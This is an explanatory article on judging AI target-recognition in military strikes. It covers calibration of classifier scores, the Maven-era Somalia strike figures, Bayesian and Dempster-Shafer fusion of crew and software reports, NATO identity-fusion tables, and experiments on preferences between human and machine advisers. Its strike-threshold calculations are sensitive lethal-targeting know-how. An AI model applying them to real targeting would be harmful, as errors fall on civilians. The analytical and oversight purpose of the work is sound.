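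Expectation can mislead people even when they have time to look. The Pulitzer Center (2023) republished an investigation of a 2018 US strike in Somalia in which the task force mistook a woman and a child for an adult man. Darkness adds to the problem, and an observer who identifies a suspect correctly can still miss other people in the house. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* summarises an investigation of 884 air operations, which found that night attacks caused the largest share of civilian casualties. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon official responsible for civilian protection, said that a suspect may be easier to find at home at night, but so may his family, and that failures to identify civilians then contributed to many of the deaths.

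People also lose skills they don't practise. Jatho and Kroll point out that operators who are supposed to catch a system's mistakes become less able to do so once the system does the daily work. A crew's recognition scores from before their unit adopted the software may therefore be higher than the crew would get now.

### What a score of 92 per cent means

A score of 92% may differ from the probability that the label is correct for this vehicle, because the software compares only the labels on its list. In a common method, the model computes a raw number for each label, then rescales these numbers so that they are positive and add up to one. Suppose the list contains only "launcher" and "tank", and the raw number for "launcher" is 2.44 higher. The score for "launcher" is then 1/(1 + e^−2.44), or 0.92. This calculation leaves out the possibility that the vehicle is a pipe truck.

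A source is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. Of every 100 vehicles that a calibrated source labels launchers with a score of 0.92, about 92 should be launchers. Suppose testers inspect 200 vehicles that an AI system labeled launchers with scores close to 0.92, and find that 150 are launchers. For that system, in those conditions, a score of 0.92 means about a 75% chance that the vehicle is a launcher. The testers can repeat this for other scores, such as 0.6 and 0.7, and give users a table that converts scores into observed frequencies.

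They can also correct the scores directly by dividing the raw numbers by a constant chosen to fit the test results. Dividing 2.44 by two gives 1.22, which turns the score of 0.92 into 0.77, close to what the testers found. With two labels, the correction never changes which one scores higher, so it makes the scores less overconfident without making the software any better at telling launchers from tanks.

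Software can be well calibrated and still be useless. If half the vehicles in an area are launchers and the software gives every vehicle a score of 0.5, it is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the commander tell which ones are launchers. Calibration also holds only in conditions like those of the test. The table that testers made in the desert may be wrong in snow, and it will make the software look too reliable on a road where launchers are rarer than they were in the test.

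Coffman wanted everything the machine reports to come with a "confidence factor". This would help only if the factor were calibrated to how often the machine is right, and even then users may trust it too much or too little. Staff can also check how often a crew's reports are right. If vehicles that a crew call "possible launchers" turn out to be launchers 40% of the time, and those they call "definite" 85% of the time, the commander can compare the crew's "possible" with the software's 0.92.

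### How many checked reports are enough

A unit can measure its own sources during exercises by having the crew and the software identify the same vehicles without sharing answers. The vehicles should include pipe trucks and decoys as well as launchers, viewed at realistic distances and in bad weather. Staff then calculate both rates separately for each condition.

Small tests can be misleading. A crew that sees 30 civilian trucks and calls none of them hostile appears to have a false-alarm rate of zero, but a crew with a true rate of 9.5% would do the same about one time in twenty. As a rule of thumb, after *n* trucks with no false alarms, a tester can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*. Showing that it is below 1% therefore takes about 300 trucks, and another 300 under trees if the commander wants the same confidence there. Few crews will ever see that many. Software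 can process thousands of stored images overnight, so its error rates will usually be better measured than the crew's, though not necessarily lower.

Records from real operations are larger but less trustworthy. A strike may destroy the evidence of what the vehicle was, and perhaps nobody goes to look. If the commander doesn't strike a vehicle, staff may never learn whether it was a launcher. Counting every struck vehicle as hostile unless somebody proves otherwise will make the false-alarm rate look very low.

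### What the Somalia strikes can and cannot show

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, November 2026) compares US strikes in Somalia before and after Maven arrived there in December 2017. It uses records from Airwars, an organisation that monitors civilian harm. Airwars builds its Somalia records from official statements, news reports, photos, videos, social media and internal military documents that journalists obtained (The Intercept, 2020).

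Bot Mutiny reports that Airwars documented 64 alleged US strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before Maven's arrival. In the two years after, the numbers were 153 and 79. The share of strikes with reports of civilians killed or injured rose from roughly one in seven to more than one in five.

Most of the threefold rise in deaths came from the number of strikes, which grew to about 2.4 times its earlier level. Deaths per strike rose by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52. The rise in the share of harmful strikes, from one in seven to one in five, could easily be chance, because there were only about nine harmful strikes before and a little over 30 after.

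Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", and his administration loosened the standard for strikes there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. Around the same time, the administration let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military came to use private contractors more. Any of these changes could have raised the number of strikes or the harm from each. Maven could have too, since its purposes include finding more targets faster, but a before-and-after comparison can't separate its effect from theirs.

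There is no public record of which strikes used Maven, so the analysis has to put every alleged strike in Somalia after December 2017 in the "after" group, whether or not Maven was involved. The US military does sometimes say whether AI was used in a particular strike. After one on 2 February 2024, Central Command told Airwars and The Independent that there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process".

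The result also depends on which count of civilian deaths is right. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, a summary of the campaign since 2007, estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths from incidents with at least fair reporting or US confirmation. US forces have confirmed five, which would leave almost no errors to study. The minimum counts in the before-and-after comparison total 104 for just four years, more than the low estimate for the whole campaign, so the comparison presumably includes some incidents with weaker evidence.

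Shabibi's cautious conclusion that nothing shows Maven reduced harm is fair. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war" but offered no figures in the remarks Bot Mutiny quotes. The article included no response from the Pentagon, which is best placed to identify the strikes that used Maven and compare them with similar strikes made without it under the same rules. To get a false-alarm rate from that comparison, investigators would also have to separate civilians mistaken for fighters from those who died beside a correctly identified target.

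## Combine the two reports and set a threshold for striking

Staff can use the crew's and the software's error rates to work out how likely the vehicle is to be a launcher when the software calls it a launcher and the crew call it a truck. This is a small example of identity fusion, combining several sources' reports on one object into a single estimate of what it is. The commander also needs a threshold, the probability above which to strike. The threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. All the numbers in the vehicle calculations are invented.

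### Bayes' rule in odds form

If the vehicle must be either a launcher or a truck, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it is a launcher once a report has come in:

P(launcher | report) = P(report | launcher) × P(launcher) ÷ P(report)

The vertical bar means "given". The same formula holds with "truck" in place of "launcher". Dividing the first version by the second removes P(report), which would be awkward to estimate, and leaves:

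odds after the report = odds before the report × P(report | launcher) ÷ P(report | truck)

The odds are the probability of a launcher divided by the probability of a truck. The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the report if the vehicle is a launcher divided by its probability if the vehicle is a truck. A ratio above one makes a launcher more likely, a ratio below one makes it less likely, and a ratio of one leaves the odds unchanged.

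Suppose 30% of the long vehicles that park under these trees are launchers. Before any report, the odds that one is a launcher are 0.30 ÷ 0.70, or 0.43. The AI system has a hit rate of 0.85 and a false-alarm rate of 0.15, so its "hostile" label has a likelihood ratio of 0.85 ÷ 0.15, or 5.7. The label raises the odds to 2.43, a probability of 71%.

By day, the crew call 80% of trucks and 10% of launchers civilian, so their report has a likelihood ratio of 0.10 ÷ 0.80, or 0.125. Multiplying the previous odds by this ratio lowers them to 0.30, which means a 23% chance that the vehicle is a launcher.

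Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 10,000 such vehicles, 3,000 are launchers and 7,000 are trucks. The software labels 2,550 of the launchers and 1,050 of the trucks hostile. The crew call 255 of those launchers and 840 of those trucks civilian. The two reports therefore conflict in this way 1,095 times, and the vehicle is a launcher in 255 of those cases, or 23%.

The crew see less at night, when they call 60% of trucks civilian but also 40% of launchers. Their civilian report is therefore weaker evidence than by day, with a likelihood ratio of 0.67. It lowers the odds of a launcher from 2.43 to 1.62, which is a probability of 62%. A commander who counted votes would have a tie in both cases, although a launcher is unlikely by day and more likely than not at night.

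The method also works when the crew report a launcher and the software labels the vehicle a truck. If the crew always say either "launcher" or "truck", then by day they say "launcher" for 90% of launchers and 20% of trucks. The chance that the vehicle is a launcher is then 25% by day and 10% at night.

Staff will rarely know the starting figure of 30% precisely. Ralston (1999), in *Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration*, expects it to come from staff's intelligence work before an operation. It should be based on what staff knew about similar vehicles in that place before either report arrived. If staff raise it because the software has just marked a launcher there, they count the software's report twice.

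### How sure the commander has to be

Let *p* be the probability that the vehicle is a launcher, *W* the cost of a wrongful strike and *M* the cost of a missed launcher. Striking has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *W*, because it is a mistake only if the vehicle is a truck. Letting the vehicle go has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Striking is the less costly choice when:

*p* ÷ (1 − *p*) > *W* ÷ *M*

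If a wrongful strike is nine times as bad as a missed launcher, a strike is justified only when the odds that the target is a launcher are above nine to one, or a probability above 90%. The probability is 23% by day and 62% at night, so the commander should hold fire in both cases.

Staff can test how much this depends on the ratio of nine. At night, striking would be the less harmful choice only if a wrongful strike were less than 1.6 times as bad as a missed launcher. By day, a missed launcher would have to be more than 3.3 times as bad as a wrongful strike. Staff can also test the starting figure. For these two reports to put the chance of a launcher at 90%, staff would have had to put it at about 93% by day or 70% at night before seeing them. If nobody on the staff would defend a starting figure that high, they don't need to settle whether the right one is 20% or 40%.

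In this example, even without the crew's contradiction, the probability would be too low to strike, because the software's label alone gives only 71%. If the crew had agreed with the software in daylight, the probability would have been 92%, just above the threshold.

Ralston, of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that serves the Pentagon, applied the same reasoning to air defence. His example, which also uses arbitrary figures, has four sources: an IFF query, a visual observer, equipment that recognises an aircraft without its cooperation, and a data network. Ralston ranks their 54 possible combinations of reports by likelihood ratio, then decides which should count as "hostile" based on how serious each kind of error would be and the share of aircraft that are friendly.

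When nine aircraft in ten are friendly, a combination needs a likelihood ratio of at least 81 to count as hostile, which is the odds that an aircraft is friendly (nine) multiplied by the ratio of the costs (also nine). His tables give a ratio that high for only two of the 54 combinations. In both, the observer and the recognition equipment agree that the aircraft is hostile, it doesn't answer the IFF query, and nobody on the network reports it as friendly. If the observer calls it friendly but the equipment indicates that it's hostile, with no IFF answer and no identification from the network, the ratio is about 8. The aircraft then counts as "unknown-assume enemy", a label that wouldn't normally lead to an attack.

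This caution means that fewer than one friendly aircraft in a thousand gets the label "hostile", but also that only 13% of hostile ones do. If 99 aircraft in 100 are friendly, the required ratio rises to 891. The strongest possible combination of reports reaches only 270, so the least harmful policy with those sources is never to call anything hostile.

### Who may set the costs

Ralston leaves command authorities to set the costs and expects their judgement to be partly subjective. He lists what they should consider, including the enemy's weapons and likely targets, how well other defences would cope, and the military and political costs of fratricide. His example groups neutral aircraft with friendly ones, so it gives no separate weight to civilians. The costs for the vehicle under the trees would have to include that weight.

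A commander whose troops are within range of the launcher is badly placed to set this ratio alone, because the commander is under pressure to strike and the people in the truck have no say. A higher headquarters, with legal and political advice, could set the ratio for several kinds of situation before an operation. The commander would then decide which situation applies, since only someone on the scene may know that the road is full of refugees or that the launcher can reach a town.

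Any commander who strikes under uncertainty is implicitly making this comparison, though some people will find it repugnant to put a number on it. A commander who is willing to strike at 75% is treating a wrongful strike as at most three times as bad as a missed launcher. Writing the ratio down lets other people object to it, but it also makes abuse easy, because someone who wants to strike can lower the ratio until the calculation permits it. Fixing the ratio before the reports arrive, and recording who changes it, would make this harder. A low ratio wouldn't excuse an attack that fails the legal standard of certainty.

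Ralston also considers limiting error rates instead of judging how bad each kind of error would be. For example, the limits could be 1% of friendly aircraft called hostile and 1% of hostile aircraft called friendly. In his example, this leaves a large share of aircraft unidentified. A low error rate can also make a particular strike look safer than it is. Suppose a source calls 1% of trucks and 50% of launchers hostile, on a road with 990 trucks and 10 launchers. It will call about ten trucks and five launchers hostile, so two-thirds of the strikes would hit trucks.

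### When both sources rely on the same evidence

Multiplying the two likelihood ratios is correct only if the sources' errors are independent. This requires that the crew's chance of missing a launcher be the same whether or not the software misses it, and that their chance of mistaking a truck for a launcher be the same whether or not the software does. The two sources' reports should still be correlated overall, since both should report "launcher" more often when there is one.

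In one of Ralston's examples, a visual report and an IFF reading are likely to have independent errors, because a person on the ground recognises an aircraft by its shape, which doesn't depend on whether its transponder is working. Ralston's other example is a report from a data network, which may not be independent because it may rest on an earlier sighting by the same kind of sensor that the commander is already using. A crew's errors are also unlikely to be independent of the classifier's if both are working from the same drone video.

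The separate error rates don't determine this. The software labels 85% of launchers hostile and the crew call 10% of them civilian, so both could happen with anywhere from 0% to 10% of launchers. The software labels 15% of trucks hostile and the crew call 80% of them civilian, so both could happen with anywhere from 0% to 15% of trucks. If this conflict never happens with trucks, it proves that the vehicle is a launcher, and if it never happens with launchers, it proves that the vehicle is a truck. Based on the error rates alone, the probability that the vehicle is a launcher could be anything from 0% to 100%.

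The 23% figure assumes that the crew's and the software's errors are independent, which gives 8.5% for launchers and 12% for trucks. The table compares it with two invented daytime tests in which the crew and the software each have the same error rates as before but tend to make mistakes on the same vehicles.

| | Independent errors | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI "hostile", crew "civilian", per 100 launchers | 8.5 | 2 | 6 |
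| AI "hostile", crew "civilian", per 100 trucks | 12 | 5 | 2 |
| Chance of a launcher after this conflict | 23% | 15% | 56% |
| Both "hostile", per 100 launchers | 76.5 | 83 | 79 |
| Both "hostile", per 100 trucks | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| Chance of a launcher when both say "hostile" | 92% | 78% | 72% |

Shared mistakes make conflicts rarer and agreement weaker evidence in both tests, but the chance of a launcher after a conflict falls in Test A and rises in Test B. When both sources report "hostile", the chance of a launcher is 78% or 72%, so the commander should hold fire. A staff that assumed the sources were independent would have calculated 92% and recommended a strike.

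The remedy is to measure joint errors. If the crew and the software have identified the same vehicles in an exercise, staff already have the data, provided they kept both results for each vehicle and not only a total for each source. The exercise will produce few conflicts, so the estimates will be rough. In operations, staff can avoid making the two reports more dependent by getting the crew's description before telling them the software's label, which could influence what they report.

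### How NATO's process computes an identity

NATO has a standard method for such calculations, STANAG 4162 (a STANAG is a NATO standardisation agreement). Public descriptions of it come mainly from people who have built systems with it. *Bayesian Multi-sensor Data Fusion for Target Identification* (Bodenmüller, 2018) describes the steps and explains how Airbus added image-recognition software as a source.

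The system first attaches each source's output to a track and converts it into a declaration, such as "IFF answer received" or "launcher". For each type of source, the system stores a table of how often the source makes each declaration about each kind of object. It looks up the declaration in this table to get a likelihood for each kind of object. For the software's "launcher" label, the likelihoods would be 0.85 for a launcher and 0.15 for a truck.

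These likelihoods are for the type of vehicle, but the commander wants to know whose it is. The next step, mapping, converts them to a common list of classes, such as own, enemy and non-aligned forces, each divided into civil and military. Suppose 40% of the enemy's long military vehicles in the area are launchers and the rest are supply trucks, while all the long civilian vehicles are trucks. The software will label 0.4 × 0.85 + 0.6 × 0.15 = 43% of the enemy military vehicles and 15% of the civilian ones as "launcher". The likelihood ratio for "enemy military" is therefore 2.9, about half the 5.7 for "launcher". Staff who skipped this step would overestimate how strongly the label indicates that a vehicle is the enemy's.

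Before combining the sources, the system checks for conflicts. It alerts the operator if one source makes a class very likely and another makes it very unlikely, or if two sources favour different classes. It can also measure the overall distance between two sources' rows of likelihoods. It then multiplies the rows together and applies Bayes' rule, using the expected mix of forces in the area as the starting probabilities. It also checks whether the combined likelihoods conflict with that mix, since a conflict may mean the mix is out of date.

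The last step turns the probabilities into an identity category. *Fusion of Identification Information from ESM Sensors and Radars* (Pietkiewicz, 2023) lists the categories in a related NATO standard as friend, assumed friend, neutral, suspect, hostile and unknown. A loss table assigns a loss to choosing each category for each class of object. For each category, the system weights the losses by the probabilities and adds them up. It then recommends the category with the lowest total, which is called the risk in the standard. A shortened example for the vehicle uses invented losses and the probabilities of 23% by day and 62% at night.

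| Category | Loss if a launcher | Loss if a truck | Risk by day | Risk at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 0 | 9 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| Suspect | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Neutral | 1 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.62 |

The recommendation is "neutral" by day and "suspect" at night. The commander holds fire in both cases, but at night has a reason to keep watching. Adding the "suspect" category also raises the threshold for "hostile", because the alternative to striking is now to watch the vehicle rather than let it go. With these losses, "hostile" has the lowest risk only when the probability that the vehicle is hostile is above about 98%.

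The losses can change with the situation. Stroscher and Schneider, in *Comprehensive Approach to Improve Identification Capabilities*, describe separate tables for different alert states and positions in the airspace. Bodenmüller mentions changing tables when peace gives way to tension or when a target enters a ship's self-defence zone. His published loss table uses symbols instead of numbers, so outsiders can't see what ratio of losses a real system uses.

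Stroscher and Schneider, who had supported the standard's development, tested a prototype in a German air-control centre in the late 1990s, using simulated and live data. They found that imprecise starting figures caused no problem when the sources were well understood. Contradictory sources could cause problems, but they say the system reliably detected such cases and could show them to the operator. Bodenmüller says the identifications from Airbus's systems matched what military operators expected, and that secrecy prevented him from publishing results. Neither paper gives an error rate, and a system that made the same mistakes as the operators would also match their expectations.

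Bodenmüller multiplies the recognition software's scores directly, as if they were likelihoods. But a calibrated score of 0.75 for "launcher" already reflects how common launchers were in the test. If half the test vehicles were launchers, the score corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 3. If three-quarters were, the ratio is 1 and the label adds no information. Staff need to convert the score to odds and divide by the odds of a launcher in the test before applying the odds of a launcher on the road in question.

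Stroscher and Schneider explain that the process also multiplies the sources' likelihoods together, which assumes that the sources' declarations are independent for a given kind of object. That assumption can fail, and the standard's 2009 edition, *Identification Data Combining Process*, has a chapter on options for dealing with dependencies. A newer edition has since replaced it. Bodenmüller recommends that headquarters exchange likelihoods rather than finished identities, because a recipient can't tell what a finished identity was based on. For example, two ships that both report "hostile" might be relying on the same classifier.

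### Dempster-Shafer theory

A crew who can see only the vehicle's cab may have no basis for saying how likely it is to be a launcher. Dempster-Shafer theory, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s, lets a source leave part of its belief uncommitted. Each source divides one unit of belief, called mass, among single possibilities and groups of them. The crew might put 0.7 on "truck" and 0.3 on "launcher or truck". Peri (2001) explains in *Approaches to Multisensor Data Fusion* that a Bayesian would typically split that 0.3 evenly between the two, while Dempster-Shafer theory keeps it on the pair.

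Suppose the AI system puts 0.8 on "launcher" and 0.2 on "launcher or truck". Dempster's rule combines the two sources by multiplying every mass from one by every mass from the other, and giving each product to whatever the two have in common:

- "Launcher" and "launcher or truck" have "launcher" in common, which receives 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24.
- "Launcher or truck" and "truck" have "truck" in common, which receives 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14.
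- The two uncommitted masses give 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 to "launcher or truck".
- "Launcher" and "truck" have nothing in common, so 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 is conflict.

The rule discards the conflict and divides the rest by 0.44 so that it adds up to one. "Launcher" gets 55%, "truck" 32% and the pair 14% (the figures are rounded, so sums may be off by a point). In the theory, the 55% is the belief in a launcher. Adding the uncommitted 14% gives its plausibility, about 68%, which is the extent to which the evidence doesn't rule out a launcher.

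### Zadeh's example and the replies

In 1984 Lotfi Zadeh argued that discarding conflict can produce absurd results. El-Mahassni and White (2015) retell his example in *A Discussion of Dempster-Shafer Theory and its Application to Identification Fusion*. One doctor gives a patient a 99% chance of meningitis and a 1% chance of a tumour. Another gives a 99% chance of concussion and a 1% chance of a tumour. Dempster's rule discards the conflicting diagnoses and gives a 100% chance of a tumour.

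The same thing can happen with the vehicle. Suppose the software assigns 0.99 to "launcher" and 0.01 to "fuel tanker", while the crew assigns 0.99 to "pipe truck" and 0.01 to "fuel tanker". The tanker is the only identification both sources allow, and it receives 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The other 0.9999 is conflict. The rule discards the conflict and divides the tanker's 0.0001 by the 0.0001 that remains, giving the tanker 100%.

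One reply is that this result follows from what the sources reported. The software ruled out a pipe truck completely by putting nothing on it, and the crew did the same with a launcher. If both were right, only a tanker is left. El-Mahassni and White note that Bayesian methods can give a similar answer when the inputs contain such zeros, and they recommend that each source leave some mass on the full list of possibilities. A small amount is enough to change the result. If each source puts 0.98 on its top candidate, 0.01 on the tanker and 0.01 on the full list, Dempster's rule gives 49% each to the launcher and the pipe truck and 1.5% to the tanker.

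Others have changed the rule. The table shows what five rules make of the original numbers for the vehicle.

| Rule | What happens to the conflict | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dempster | It disappears | Tanker 100% |
| Transferable belief model | It goes to "none of these" | None of these 99.99%, tanker 0.01% |
| Yager | It goes to the full list | Undecided 99.99%, tanker 0.01% |
| Dubois and Prade | Each part goes to the pair in conflict | Launcher or pipe truck 98%, pairs including the tanker 2%, tanker 0.01% |
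| Proportional redistribution | It returns to the single possibilities | Launcher and pipe truck 49.5% each, tanker 1% |

Farrell (2022), in *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification*, prefers Philippe Smets's transferable belief model. He argues that such extreme conflict suggests the true answer, perhaps a crane, isn't on the list at all. But one source may instead be wrong, or the sources may be describing different vehicles. The model also has a weakness when the commander has to decide, because Farrell's formula for turning masses into probabilities divides by one minus the conflict. In Zadeh's example that is 0.0001 ÷ 0.0001, which puts the tanker back at 100%. The model helps only if the commander sees the conflict figure before anyone does that division.

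Dubois and Prade's rule seems to fit the commander's situation most closely. Farrell explains that combining reports with "or" makes sense when at least one source is reliable but nobody knows which. The result, "launcher or pipe truck", is true but doesn't settle whether to strike. El-Mahassni and White also point out a serious drawback: adding one source with no information wipes out everything the others contributed.

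### Choosing a method

Dempster-Shafer theory doesn't need a starting probability, which can be a defect when deciding whether to strike, though its supporters count it as an advantage. The calculation that gave "launcher" 55% would give the same answer on a road where half the vehicles are launchers and on one where almost none are. Staff can add the starting probability as another source, but then they need a number the theory was meant to make unnecessary. If they don't know it, they learn more by trying a range of values in Bayes' rule than by leaving it out, because they can see whether the decision changes.

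Bayes' rule doesn't measure how much two reports conflict, so a probability of 62% could come from two weak reports or from two strong ones that nearly cancel out. NATO's process adds separate checks for conflict. Dempster's rule calculates the conflict as an intermediate step and then discards it, but staff can keep the figure as a warning. A high conflict figure is a good reason to check that both reports concern the same object.

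A single threshold also requires a single probability, and several formulas can derive one from Dempster-Shafer masses. El-Mahassni and White tried four on the same combined evidence. Two made one friendly type the most likely, at 42% and 43%. Another made a hostile type the most likely, at 51%, and the fourth gave each of the three candidates a probability of one third. With a threshold of 50%, the choice of formula alone would have decided whether the system called the target hostile.

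Differences in accuracy seem to depend more on the inputs than on the theory. Peri compared a Bayesian and a Dempster-Shafer classifier on four simulated targets. With one way of assigning masses, the Bayesian classifier generally did better, except when its model of the targets was wrong in one particular way. With another, the two were equally accurate when their models were right, and Dempster-Shafer was slightly better when they were wrong. The simulations didn't include people, so they don't show which method helps a commander most.

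Bayes' rule is much easier to explain. A staff officer can tell the commander that, of 1,095 conflicts like this one, 255 would involve a launcher, and the commander can ask where each number came from. A mass of 0.7 is harder to question because statisticians still disagree about what a mass means. Bayes' rule is the better basis when staff have measured error rates. If they have only a crew's impression, an uncommitted mass represents what the crew know more accurately than an invented error rate, but it gives the commander little reason to strike.

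## Check for a preference between human and machine: experiments with two conflicting advisers

A commander can know how often the crew and the software are wrong and still favour one of them. In 2002, the automated warning systems on a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane told one pilot to climb and the other to descend. An air traffic controller, apparently unaware of the other plane's path, told the first pilot to descend instead. The first pilot followed the controller, the other followed his warning system, and the planes collided. *Differences in Trust between Human and Automated Decision Aids*, by Pearson, Welk and colleagues, uses the accident to explain why such choices need study. The accident is weak evidence of what people usually do, because cases in which a pilot rightly follows a controller against a warning don't make the news.

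### What a two-adviser experiment measures

In a two-adviser experiment, participants receive conflicting advice from a human and a machine and must choose between them. In most research on trust in machines, each participant has only one adviser at a time. For example, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares West Point cadets with the general public. Participants identify an aircraft, receive an identification from either an AI system or a human analyst, and can then change their answer.

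A one-adviser experiment measures how far people trust a machine over themselves. The result depends partly on their confidence in their own judgement and partly on laziness, since accepting a recommendation saves work. Neither applies in the same way to a commander who hasn't seen the vehicle under the trees, because both reports come from other sources and believing the crew takes no more effort than believing the software. *Confiance et biais d'automatisation* (Marchand, Maille and colleagues, 2024) similarly distinguishes the bias between a person and a single aid from the bias between two aids.

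### French aircrew choose between a JTAC and an AI drone

Marchand and colleagues tested 37 student pilots, aged 20 to 28, and 37 operational pilots and navigators from fighter squadrons, aged 29 to 46. All were men. The operational aircrew had real experience of close air support (attacking ground targets near friendly troops). Participants imagined flying such a mission with two advisers, a JTAC on the ground and an autonomous AI drone.

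In each trial, the screen showed a description of the target, a satellite image from each adviser, and a reliability figure for each adviser (20%, 50%, 70% or 90%). The images showed different places that both fitted the description, and the researchers had matched them so that neither image by itself was more likely to be chosen. Participants had five seconds to click on the image they thought showed the target. Each of the 16 combinations of reliability figures came up four times, making 64 trials.

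The table gives the share of trials in which participants chose the JTAC's image. A *p*-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. The researchers counted a difference as significant if *p* was below 0.05.

| More reliable adviser | Students | Operational aircrew | Difference between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (16 trials) | 60% | 71% | Not significant (*p* = 0.08) |
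| JTAC (24 trials) | 76% | 89% | Significant (*p* = 0.03) |
| AI drone (24 trials) | 37% | 28% | Not significant (*p* = 0.25) |

When the advisers were equally reliable, the operational aircrew clearly preferred the JTAC. The students' 60% preference for the JTAC could be due to chance (*p* = 0.07). The researchers conclude that the preference is stronger among experienced aircrew, but the difference between the groups was not significant, so this is only suggestive. They had predicted that older and more experienced people would favour the AI. The preference was about as strong when both advisers were 20% reliable as when both were 90% reliable.

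When one adviser was more reliable, both groups usually chose that adviser, but they did so more often if it was the JTAC. Students followed the more reliable adviser in 76% of trials when it was the JTAC and 63% when it was the drone. For the operational aircrew, the figures were 89% and 72%. So the aircrew paid more attention to reliability than the students did, whichever adviser was more reliable. Participants also chose the JTAC more often when the drone was ahead by 20 points in reliability than when it was ahead by 30 or more.

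### When a preference costs accuracy

Suppose exactly one of the two images shows the target, and let *q* be the share of such conflicts in which the drone is right. If a pilot has no other clue and sides with the drone in a share *s* of them, he is right this often:

*s* × *q* + (1 − *s*) × (1 − *q*)

If the two advisers are equally reliable and make their mistakes independently, *q* is one half, and the formula gives one half whatever the value of *s*. The aircrew's preference for the JTAC at equal reliability therefore did not reduce their accuracy, and would not have done so even if they had chosen him every time.

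Siding with the less reliable adviser lowers accuracy. If the drone is right 90% of the time and the JTAC 70%, and their errors are independent, then only the drone is right in 0.9 × 0.3 = 27% of cases and only the JTAC in 0.7 × 0.1 = 7%. A pilot who always followed the drone would therefore be right in 27 of every 34 conflicts, or 79%. A pilot who followed it in 72% of conflicts, the aircrew's average, would be right 63% of the time, and one who followed it in 63%, the students' rate, would be right 58% of the time.

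A preference between sources can matter even when they are equally accurate. If the crew call vehicles hostile more readily than the software does, a commander who habitually believes the crew will order more wrongful strikes and miss fewer launchers.

A commander also usually has more to go on than the French participants did, such as the crew's description of the load. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which models how people use advice from an AI system, separates how often they follow it when it is right from how often they follow it when it is wrong. The same distinction can be made with two advisers. If the software and the crew are equally likely to be right in a conflict, a commander who sides with the software in 80% of the conflicts where it is right and 40% of those where it is wrong will be right 70% of the time (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7). A fixed preference for either adviser would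 be right only 50% of the time. The experiment with French aircrew measured preference well because it removed the evidence participants could have used to judge which report was right, but this also means it can't show how well experienced people tell good reports from bad ones.

### Reasons to doubt that the aircrew were biased

Some choices that look like bias may have been sensible. The reliability figures were only labels on a screen, and participants never found out whether an adviser had been right. An operational pilot may not have believed that a qualified JTAC could be right only 20% of the time. If he put the figure at 70%, choosing the JTAC over a drone labelled 50% was reasonable. Aircrew also learn to attack where the JTAC directs them, so some may have been following procedure. Marchand and colleagues suggest that squadron training and real missions may explain why the operational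 aircrew answered more alike than the students.

Participants also sometimes chose the drone when the JTAC was more reliable. Students did so in 24% of trials and operational aircrew in 11%. They had five seconds per trial, so some of these choices were probably due to haste, which would also have produced some of the choices for a less reliable JTAC. A better measure of the preference for the human is how much more often participants followed the more reliable adviser when it was the JTAC than when it was the drone. The gap was 13 percentage points for students and 17 for operational aircrew, and the difference between the two groups was far from statistically significant.

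The groups also differed in age and experience, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Participants faced no consequences for a wrong answer and had to pick an image even when both advisers were probably wrong, whereas a commander could refuse to attack on such evidence. Pilots and navigators also do a different job from a commander who receives reports through a staff and may have several minutes to compare them.

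### Convoy routes and the effect of risk

In *Human–Human Reliance in the Context of Automation*, Lyons and Stokes (2011) had 40 people choose a route for a military convoy. A human adviser explicitly recommended one route, while an automated map gave information that pointed to another. The potential for attack along the routes varied from low to moderate to high across three scenarios. Participants followed the human less often when the risk was higher, which suggests that they relied more on the map. But when asked which adviser they intended to rely on, they reported no difference.

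Pearson and colleagues used the same task in 2016 with 126 students, whose average age was 19. The map showed the sites of past roadside bombs and the areas the enemy held, so a participant could see which route had the fewest threats. In a 30-second video, an intelligence officer recommended a different route, based on separate information. Neither adviser recommended the third route. Each student made one choice, then filled in questionnaires about trust, workload and risk.

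*In Automation We Trust?* (Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn, 2016), a further analysis of the experiment, found that students who thought the situation was riskier said they trusted the officer more. Each rise of one standard deviation (a measure of how much people's scores vary) in perceived risk went with a rise of 0.20 standard deviations in trust in him. That trust was more strongly linked to a student's general tendency to trust others, at 0.50. Trust in the map did not depend on perceived risk. The students chose the officer's route slightly more often than the map's, but the difference was not statistically significant.

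The two experiments measured different things, although their findings about risk seem to contradict each other. Lyons and Stokes changed the risk and recorded which route people chose. In the 2016 experiment everyone faced the same situation, and the researchers compared students who found it frightening with students who didn't. The researchers found a link between perceived risk and trust but none between perceived risk and the choice of route. The students also rated the officer after choosing a route, so some may have been justifying their choice.

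Raising the risk may also have changed the evidence participants saw. If a high-risk scenario put more past attacks on the map, and some were on the route the human recommended, participants had a good reason to reject his advice, regardless of how they felt about machines. Pearson and colleagues also caution that the human adviser's recommendations in the earlier experiment may not have been consistent between scenarios, and that 40 participants is a small sample.

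Another possible explanation is that the participants differed in age and experience. According to Marchand and colleagues, Lyons and Stokes recruited their participants at an air base; 40% were military, and the average age was 36. Perhaps older people with military experience turn to the machine when the risk is high, and students don't.

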